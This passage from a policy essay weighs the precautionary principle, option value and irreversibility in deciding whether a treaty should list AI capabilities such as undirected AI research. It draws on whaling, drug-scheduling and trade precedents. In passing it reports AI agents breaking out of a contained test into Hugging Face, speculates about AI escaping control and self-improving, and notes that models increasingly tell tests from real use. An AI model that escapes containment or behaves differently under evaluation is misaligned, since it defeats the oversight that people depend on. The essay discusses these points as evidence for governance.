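Pandemics are a realistic threat. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population. But a listing would make such a disaster worse only if the research it banned would have stopped it. Entry B would leave AI research in biology legal, so for the listing to make a pandemic worse, three things would have to be true. Undirected AI research would have to produce much better AI before the pandemic, people directing AI systems would have to be unable to do the same in time, and the better AI would have to keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe.

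Covid-19 gives some reason to doubt the last step. Moderna settled on its vaccine design on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, so a faster design would have saved little time. Better AI might help in other ways, for example by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. It might also help a terrorist design a virus, in which case listing could make a pandemic less likely.

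War over enforcement is a more direct danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to advanced AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He added that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. If a treaty's members followed this advice against a nuclear-armed state, enforcing a listing meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause a nuclear war.

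The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Rendall uses that decision to show why governments shouldn't act only on the theory they find most convincing. A senator might think there is a 40% chance that Iraq is armed and likely to attack, a 30% chance that it is armed but other countries can deter it, and a 30% chance that it has no such weapons. The first theory is the most likely and favours war, but there is a 60% chance that peace is the better choice. A treaty member that suspected a secret AI project could easily make the same mistake of acting on the most likely theory alone.

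However, leaving a capability off the schedule could also lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. So a state might attack with or without a treaty. Listing the capability might even reduce the danger by reassuring each government that its rivals had stopped pursuing it. The risk of war calls for care in how a treaty authorises force, but it does not clearly justify omitting Entry B.

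### How plausible must a catastrophe be?

The easiest way to avoid Manson's objection is to ignore far-fetched disasters. Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, observes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But it is hard to decide which possibilities are realistic, and Gardiner admits that he has no principled way to do it.

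Some versions of the principle require a causal mechanism. Boyer-Kassem discusses a formulation that applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), the philosopher Henry Shue sets a stricter standard. People must understand the mechanism well, and the conditions for it to operate must already be building up, but he does not require a precise probability.

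Experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI passes a test like this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also found wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is.

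The break-in at Hugging Face, five months later, is good evidence for part of the mechanism, because the agents worked together in ways OpenAI had not intended. It is much weaker evidence for the remaining steps, in which AI systems improve themselves, keep people from regaining control and cause a catastrophe. On Shue's test, the conditions do seem to be building up, but the later steps are poorly understood. A body could reasonably count loss of control as a realistic threat if it requires only a plausible mechanism, but the case is doubtful if the mechanism must be well understood.

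Nuclear war over enforcement passes either test if the treaty lets members attack a nuclear power, because people understand how wars escalate. The pandemic in the table is harder to classify. A severe pandemic is realistic, but there is little evidence that undirected AI research is the one thing that could stop it. If the body excludes that column for lack of evidence, listing becomes the maximin choice again. The body has to test every step of both stories by the same standard to be fair, and Steel's consistency requirement would also require this.

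Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a principle requires before it applies, the less useful it is under scientific uncertainty, the situation people wanted it for. If the body refused to count loss of control until someone had observed it, maximin would never recommend Entry B in time. If it accepted any story without an obvious error, it would have to count the engineered virus again. A sensible evidence threshold may lie between these extremes, but governments will disagree about where, and their choice may decide the vote.

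### Is one catastrophe more likely than the other?

When both catastrophes are realistic, the body can ask which is more likely. Rendall thinks this is how precaution avoids paralysis. Almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, but usually there is no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Climate change is different because scientists have a well-developed, evidence-backed theory of why higher emissions are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall would therefore limit precaution to a few threats of this kind, including nuclear war.

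The comparison is easier if each story is broken into steps. The numbers here are invented and cover the next ten years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a system of the kind Entry B covers if it stays legal, a 20% chance that such a system escapes human control, and a 20% chance that this leads to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of catastrophe without the listing. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic, a 10% chance that only undirected AI research could have stopped it, and a 50% chance that governments refuse to lift the listing in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that could have been stopped without the listing.

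On these numbers, the AI catastrophe is twenty times as likely as the pandemic. Leaving Entry B unlisted costs 20 units on average, while listing it costs about 11, including 10 from lost progress. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% instead of 2%, it would still be ten times as likely as the pandemic, but listing would cost slightly more on average than not listing. Comparing the catastrophes is therefore enough only if ordinary losses matter little, as Gardiner's second condition requires. Otherwise the body again has to weigh all the costs and benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves a related result for two formulations of precaution, which are hard to reconcile with accepting any catastrophic risk in exchange for ordinary benefits.

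The body can also list a capability without believing it will probably cause a disaster. Rendall illustrates this with fire insurance. One adviser says your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance the first adviser is right. A policy that costs $200 and would pay $500,000 is still worth buying, because its average payout is $230.

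This reasoning requires probabilities, though, and Gardiner's first condition is that nobody has reliable ones. Rough ranges might be enough. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes one basis for focusing on the worst case, ambiguity aversion, in which people who can't assign exact probabilities decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. Suppose that estimates run from 0.1% to 10% for the AI catastrophe and from 0.01% to 1% for the pandemic. If the body uses the highest figure in each range, the expected loss is 100 units from not listing and about 20 from listing, so it should list. This rule is less extreme than maximin, which ignores probabilities entirely. But only the highest estimate in each range affects the result, so both camps would have a reason to look for the expert who gives the highest one.

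Some comparisons are too uncertain even for ranges. Rendall discusses the possibility that television broadcasts will attract visitors from space, who might save the Earth or destroy it. He is reluctant to dismiss completely a faint hunch that destruction is more likely, but a treaty body can't ban a technology on that basis. The later steps of the AI story rest on more than a hunch, but on much less evidence than climate science does.

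### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

In 2006, the philosophers John Weckert and Jim Moor suggested another answer, which does not depend on likelihood. People generally have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it. If a company's AI escapes control and kills millions of people, the company has caused their deaths. If a treaty body bans research that might have stopped a deadly virus, it has failed to prevent deaths that the virus caused. A government that accepts this distinction should therefore worry more about the AI catastrophe, even if the two are equally likely.

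Clarke objects that the duties are sometimes of the same kind. War over enforcement is a clear example, because states that bombed a data centre would be causing harm themselves. He also thinks that the stronger duty can give way when enough lives are at stake. In his example, a well-meaning passer-by is about to set off a bomb by accident, and it seems right to knock him out with a rock because nothing else would stop him. A ban that left millions of people to die in a pandemic would be hard to excuse just because a virus had killed them. The distinction might decide between options that are otherwise close, but policymakers would still need to estimate how many people each choice puts in danger.

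### Must states regulate AI's extinction risk?

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution, combined with the right to life in human rights law, gives states a duty to act on AI's extinction risk. Under that right, a state must not only avoid killing people but also take steps to protect them from threats to their lives.

They argue, in part, that existing rules do not deal with this risk. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to people, but does not directly address human extinction. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated advanced models because of their potential for catastrophe. As evidence that the threat is serious, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is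 more than four years old and covered researchers who work on language, so it is a poor guide to current expert opinion.

Supporters of listing AI capabilities can cite Sunstein's work on catastrophes against critics who quote his paralysis objection. Extinction is the worst catastrophe, and nobody can put a reliable probability on it, so it is the kind of case in which he takes precaution seriously. The drawback of citing him is that he would also ask what catastrophes the regulation might cause.

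The argument from precaution and the right to life does not resolve cases where catastrophe is possible whether or not a capability is listed. Its premises are that the harm could be enormous and irreversible and that the probability of harm is uncertain. Both are also true of a deadly pandemic or a nuclear war over enforcement, and the people who would die in them have the same right to life. If listing a capability reduced one of these dangers and increased another, a state would have a duty to act against both, and the argument would give no basis for deciding which should come first.

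A duty to regulate is also weaker than a duty to list. A state could try to meet a duty to regulate by testing models for dangerous capabilities, requiring companies to report accidents or paying for safety research. The argument is strongest against governments that do nothing, and it does not justify ignoring the side effects of the measures governments take.

### Precautions with less dangerous side effects

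If the body can't tell which catastrophe is more likely, it may be able to make one of them less severe. Turner and Hartzell write that a "precautionary measure" can mean giving up an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm while the activity continues, or arranging in advance to repair the damage. Listing a capability is a way of giving it up, and the body can combine a listing with measures that limit the harm from a pandemic. For example, governments could stockpile protective equipment, build spare vaccine factories and pay for human-directed AI research in biology.

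Suppose these preparations cost another 5 units and cut the loss from the pandemic from 1,000 to 200.

| | AI stays under control, no pandemic | AI escapes control | Severe pandemic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not list | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| List | −10 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| List and prepare for pandemics | −15 | −15 | −200 | −200 |

Maximin now recommends the listing with preparations, and the body doesn't need to know which disaster is more likely. The danger of war needs a different remedy. The treaty could enforce Entry B by cutting off violators' chip supply, and it could forbid members to attack data centres on their own authority. This would weaken enforcement and so increase the chance that somebody builds the system anyway.

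The table assumes that the preparations work. If governments count the bare possibility that the preparations fail, the worst outcome returns to −1,000 and the options tie again. Opponents of listing can also improve their own option, for instance by requiring every undirected AI research system to run in an isolated data centre that people can switch off. The body would then be comparing two safety measures, preparations and containment. Governments have practised stockpiling and vaccination for decades and know roughly how often these measures fail. Nobody has tried to switch off an AI system that had become much more capable than the people in charge of it, and containment failed in the July break-in. This favours listing Entry B with preparations, unless developers can show that their containment works.

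## Does limiting precaution to irreversible harm answer it?

Another reply to the paralysis objection is to limit precaution to harms that nobody can undo. If a treaty body lists Entry B and later discovers that undirected AI research would have been safe, it can take the entry off the schedule. But if it leaves the capability unlisted and an AI system escapes human control, no later vote will bring it back under control.

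### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

Sunstein himself proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He thinks regulators who face an irreversible loss, but do not know how likely it is or when it might happen, should be willing to give something up to keep their options open, so that they can decide again when they know more.

The word "irreversible" needs some care, because in one sense every decision is irreversible. A government that bans a product for a year, for example, cannot give anyone that year back. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein separates losses that take away future choices from losses that nothing can make up for. Human extinction is both kinds of loss. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives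 the example of a forest that farmers have cleared. A new forest may eventually look much like the old one, but it will have different ecological features.

### Why an open choice has a value

The economics behind the principle dates from 1974, when Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions. The OECD explains their reasoning with a choice between keeping a forest and turning it into farmland. The government knows what the farms would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. If the government has to decide once and for all, it will clear the forest whenever farming looks better on average. But if it waits, it may learn what the forest is worth and can still clear it later. The government should therefore count the loss of that chance when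 it considers clearing the forest now.

The argument applies even if nobody dislikes risk, but only if people learn something by waiting. The OECD notes that there is nothing to gain by delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

The gain from waiting, called quasi-option value or option value, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment. It can be large or small. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay on average for cleaner water. Nobody appears to have estimated option value for an AI capability.

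People seem to understand the idea. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less now.

### A listing decision in two periods

Suppose a treaty body can vote on a capability now and again in five years. If the capability is safe, leaving it unlisted brings a gain of 10 units in each five-year period. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case leaving it unlisted brings a gain of 10 in the first period and a loss of 200 in the second. Researchers will know by the second vote whether the capability is safe, but by then an unlisted capability will have spread too far for anyone to prevent the loss.

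The body has three options:

- **Do not list:** 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = 10 + 9 − 20 = −1
- **List permanently:** 0
- **List now and delist if the capability proves safe:** 0 + (0.9 × 10) = 9

If the body thinks its vote is final, it compares two options with similar values, −1 and 0. A listing it can revise is worth 9, far more than either, so its option value is 9 − 0 = 9.

This result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the body could still withdraw an unlisted capability after learning that it was harmful, not listing would be worth 10 + 9 = 19. It would then be better to allow the capability first and restrict it later if necessary.

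The result also depends on whether the listing can be reversed. If governments block delisting half the time, even when the capability is safe, the value of listing falls from 9 to 4.5. If the delay causes an irreversible loss of 12, for example because people die waiting for a treatment, the value falls from 9 to −3, which is worse than not listing.

The table also shows how likely harm has to be before each kind of listing is better than none.

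| Type of listing | Value if the chance of harm is 10% | Better than not listing if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Delisted whenever the capability proves safe | 9 | 5% |
| Delisting blocked half the time | 4.5 | 7.3% |
| Permanent | 0 | 9.5% |
| Delisted whenever the capability proves safe, but delay causes a loss of 12 | −3 | 11% |

The probability of harm must therefore be nearly twice as high to justify a permanent listing as to justify one that the body can reliably remove. Opponents who expect a "temporary" restriction to last forever have good reason to demand more evidence, even if they agree with everyone else about the danger.

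### When does the prospect of learning justify more caution?

The body in this example can only list a capability or not list it. Many policies are a matter of degree, such as a limit on how many copies of an AI system a company may run, and the prospect of learning has a less obvious effect on them. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic in the second. The damage depends on how much has built up, as it does with carbon dioxide. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, except that scientists in one will learn more before the second period, and asked whether that society should consume less now.

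Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better information will let people adjust their later consumption to the danger, so they can expect to be better off and can afford to consume more today. But they may also learn something that makes them change their consumption a lot, so their future is more variable, and this is a reason to hold back. Which effect is stronger depends on how people value consumption. If *v* is the value, or utility, of consumption, the two relevant measures are:

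- absolute risk aversion: *A* = −*v*″/*v*′
- absolute prudence: *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″

Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they want to save more when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for small risks or risks with only two possible levels of damage, better information justifies more caution now if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and less caution if it is less than twice risk aversion.

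Economists often assume that *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), where *c* is consumption. Then *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so *P* is greater than 2*A* only if *γ* is less than 1. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, the same *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 2 or 3, as in several of Jones's examples, the prospect of learning is a reason to be less careful today, before irreversibility is taken into account. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not establish which case applies.

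They then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove what has already built up. This gives people another reason for caution, because a society that has consumed too much may be unable to correct its mistake. In a numerical example with *γ* at 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With *γ* at 2, the effects worked against each other, and better information sometimes raised consumption and sometimes lowered it.

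Other economists think irreversibility supports caution more often than this suggests. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the condition on *P* and *A* is sufficient but not necessary, so more caution may still be right when the condition isn't met. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

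This dispute matters less for a simple vote on a listing. Narain and colleagues point out that the original result by Arrow, Fisher and Henry covers all-or-nothing choices, even when waiting involves a loss. In such cases, the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting, though a large enough loss can still outweigh it, as the loss of 12 did in the example. The dispute matters more if the treaty lets the body adjust a limit on computing power from year to year. An official could not then justify a tighter limit just by saying that scientists will soon know more.

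### Which choice is easier to undo?

The clearest irreversible step in AI is publishing a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not get back copies people had already downloaded.

By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026 and restore them later because both ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. In the two-period example, a hosted model resembles the capability that the body can still withdraw, worth 19 if left unlisted, while published weights resemble the one it can't withdraw, worth −1. Option value therefore supports banning the publication of weights for models with the Entry A capability much more strongly than banning the use of those models through a monitored service.

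But a company that withdraws a service cannot undo what people have already done with it. OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face only after they had broken in. Thieves may also copy the weights of a hosted model. Control over publication would be even less adequate for Entry B, because a system that improves its successors might escape from its developer's data centre before anyone decided whether to publish it.

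A listing can also do permanent damage. People can die during the delay, or a careful country can lose a lead it never regains. Gollier and colleagues cite a related point by the economist Charles Kolstad. A society that invests heavily in pollution control and then learns that the pollution is harmless can't immediately recover the investment. In Kolstad's model, this irreversibility can make early precaution a mistake.

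If a treaty said "no party may risk irreversible harm", critics could therefore raise the paralysis objection against it, as they do against the strong form. Sunstein avoids this by asking how much keeping an option open is worth instead of forbidding every irreversible loss. He accepts that irreversible losses can occur on both sides, so the body again has to weigh them. The principle still helps because it adds the question of whether a loss can be undone, which is often easier to answer than how likely a disaster is. Experts who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree that nobody can recall its weights once they are released.

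### Do listings come off the schedule?

A body that can list a capability can legally delist it, but its voting rules may make this difficult. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and requires a three-quarters majority to change its schedule. If 75 parties vote for an entry and 70 of the 100 later want to remove it, the entry stays.

Something similar happened with whaling. The International Whaling Commission keeps its catch limits in a schedule, which it can amend by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Under the amendment, the commission was to carry out a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest" and then consider other limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used. In 2018 it voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal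 to allow some commercial whaling again, and Japan left the following year.

The commission did learn more about whales, but many members had come to oppose killing them no matter how many there were. Their view is reasonable, and it may have prevented a return to overhunting. It also meant the members could not agree on what the review was supposed to decide. Governments might similarly list Entry B because they fear losing control of AI, then keep it because it protects jobs or because they dislike the companies that would benefit from its removal.

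Other listings last because nobody reviews them. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs put cannabis in Schedule IV, its category for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. The World Health Organization's expert committee did not fully review cannabis until 2018. On the committee's advice, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from Schedule IV in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, though the drug remains controlled under Schedule I.

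CITES has been more flexible. In 1987 its members moved some populations of the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, out of the appendix that bans commercial trade, so that people in the Andes could sell wool from live animals. But under the members' guidelines, removing a species takes longer than listing one. The species must first spend time in the less strict appendix while officials monitor the effects of trade over at least two intervals between the treaty's conferences, which usually meet every three years.

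These are well-known cases, so they may overstate how often listings get stuck. An AI listing would also have powerful opponents, because companies would want to sell the listed systems. But it could create supporters too, such as operators of approved testing facilities under the amended Entry A, who would lose their exclusive business if the entry were removed from the schedule.

### Can people learn while a capability is listed?

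In the two-period example, researchers find out by the second vote whether the capability is safe. If they had only a 50% chance of finding out, the value of listing would fall from 9 to 4.5, as it does when governments block delisting half the time. If they had no chance of finding out, the body would have no reason to delist, and the value would be zero.

People can learn about some dangers only by taking the risk. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the economic case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. The paper's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Greenhouse trials may not show how a crop will affect wild plants, so a government that waits for this evidence before allowing any release may never get it.

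Entry A has less of this problem. Investigators can study past break-ins, and approved facilities can record what the systems do. Governments can also measure how quickly software companies repair flaws, which affects how dangerous the capability is. If repairs became much faster, the body could reasonably relax the entry even if it had learned nothing new about the AI systems.

Entry B is closer to Charlier's case. People could study AI systems that do research under human direction and check whether the systems' proposals would have been safe to follow without supervision. That would be useful evidence, but it would not show how an undirected system behaves after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom's argument for pausing only once the system exists rests on the same difficulty.

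The evidence also has to be reliable. Suppose researchers have a test that passes every safe capability in the example but also half of the harmful ones. If the body delisted whatever passed, the listing would be worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.05 × 200) = −1. The body would do better to ignore the test and keep the entry, so the test would add no option value. This is a concern for AI because the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

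### Provisional listing and review

Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health closely matches the option-value argument. It lets a member adopt a measure provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the member must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In 1999 the Appellate Body ruled that Japan could not rely on this clause for its testing rules on imported fruit and nuts, because it had not met these duties. A similar clause in an AI treaty would require parties that list a capability to pay for research on it, and a tribunal could rule against them if they did not.

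Provisional controls can also help a treaty body act in time. Under the 1961 drug convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order governments to control a new substance provisionally while the World Health Organization is still evaluating it. This is a precedent for freezing publication of a model's weights while an AI entry is under review.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends regular review and updating as the normal way to regulate any new technology. The whaling case shows that a promise to review is not enough, so the treaty has to specify what evidence would end a listing and what happens if the parties disagree.

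### Expiry dates

An expiry date puts more pressure on governments because the listing ends unless they act, but they can keep renewing it. The temporary American order against fentanyl-related substances had an expiry date, so legislators had to vote again to keep it in force. Congress extended it repeatedly and made the ban permanent in 2025.

Automatic expiry has a more serious drawback for AI. A listing can expire before anyone has learned whether the capability is safe, which could destroy the option that the listing was meant to preserve. If renewal needs a three-quarters majority, just over a quarter of the parties can block it. Developers could then publish weights that nobody can recall, even if the parties restored the listing a month later. In the two-period example, removing the listing at the second vote without knowing whether the capability is safe would lose 11 units on average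 (9 − 20).

The Stockholm Convention sets expiry dates for exemptions rather than listings. Most registrations to keep using a listed chemical lapse after five years unless the parties extend them. This is safer if the chemical is dangerous, but it doesn't correct a mistaken listing.

A better arrangement might make removal from the list depend on an expert finding and make that finding hard to block. World Trade Organization rules work similarly in trade disputes, where members adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a capability would stay listed until experts found it safe, even if members were deadlocked, and a minority could not then block its removal.

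### Research exemptions

A research exemption allows people to learn about a capability while it is listed, but its wording matters. The Stockholm Convention generally exempts amounts used for "laboratory-scale research". A chemist can study a few grams of a listed chemical without putting much of it into the environment. Limiting quantity would not make AI research safe in the same way.

The whaling convention lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research and decide how many whales may be killed. Japan used this exemption to continue whaling in the Antarctic after the ban on commercial whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". An AI treaty should not let a government be the only judge of whether its own companies are doing safety research.

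An exemption can also be too narrow to use. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances allows scientific work on drugs in its strictest schedule, such as LSD and psilocybin, but only under close government control. Clinical research on these drugs nearly stopped for decades. Licensing was partly responsible, but funding and scientific interest had already declined. In 2018, American regulators classed psilocybin as a potential breakthrough in treating depression, so the gap in research may have delayed a useful treatment.

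For Entry B, a treaty body has to compare what it would learn from an exemption with the chance that the research causes the harm. Suppose that in the two-period example researchers have a 50% chance of learning whether the capability is safe without an exemption and are certain to learn with one. The exemption raises the value of listing from 4.5 to 9. But if the capability is harmful, there is a probability *k* that it escapes from the laboratory and causes the loss of 200. The exemption is worthwhile if:

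9 − (0.1 × *k* × 200) > 4.5

So *k* must be below 22.5%. If the loss were 20,000 instead of 200, *k* would have to be below about 0.2%. An exemption for research on a possible cause of extinction therefore needs extremely good containment, and the July break-in began in a test that OpenAI believed it had contained.

A treaty could adapt the regulatory sandbox that Kaivanto discusses by starting with weak systems and allowing stronger ones only after the containment had worked. A version of Entry B that combines this with a provisional listing might read:

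> **Entry B, provisional version (invented).** This entry covers AI systems that carry out AI research without human direction, and it lasts three years. Before it ends, an expert panel must report whether people can reliably check such systems. If the panel finds that they can, the entry lapses unless three-quarters of the parties vote to keep it. Otherwise it continues for another three years. Researchers approved by the panel may study these systems, starting with the weakest, in inspected facilities with no connection to outside networks.

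The panel would have a lot of power, so governments would fight over who sat on it. They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as reliable checking. Otherwise, the panel could extend the entry every three years without ever deciding whether the systems were safe. The listing would then be permanent in practice, which in the two-period example is worth 0 instead of 9.
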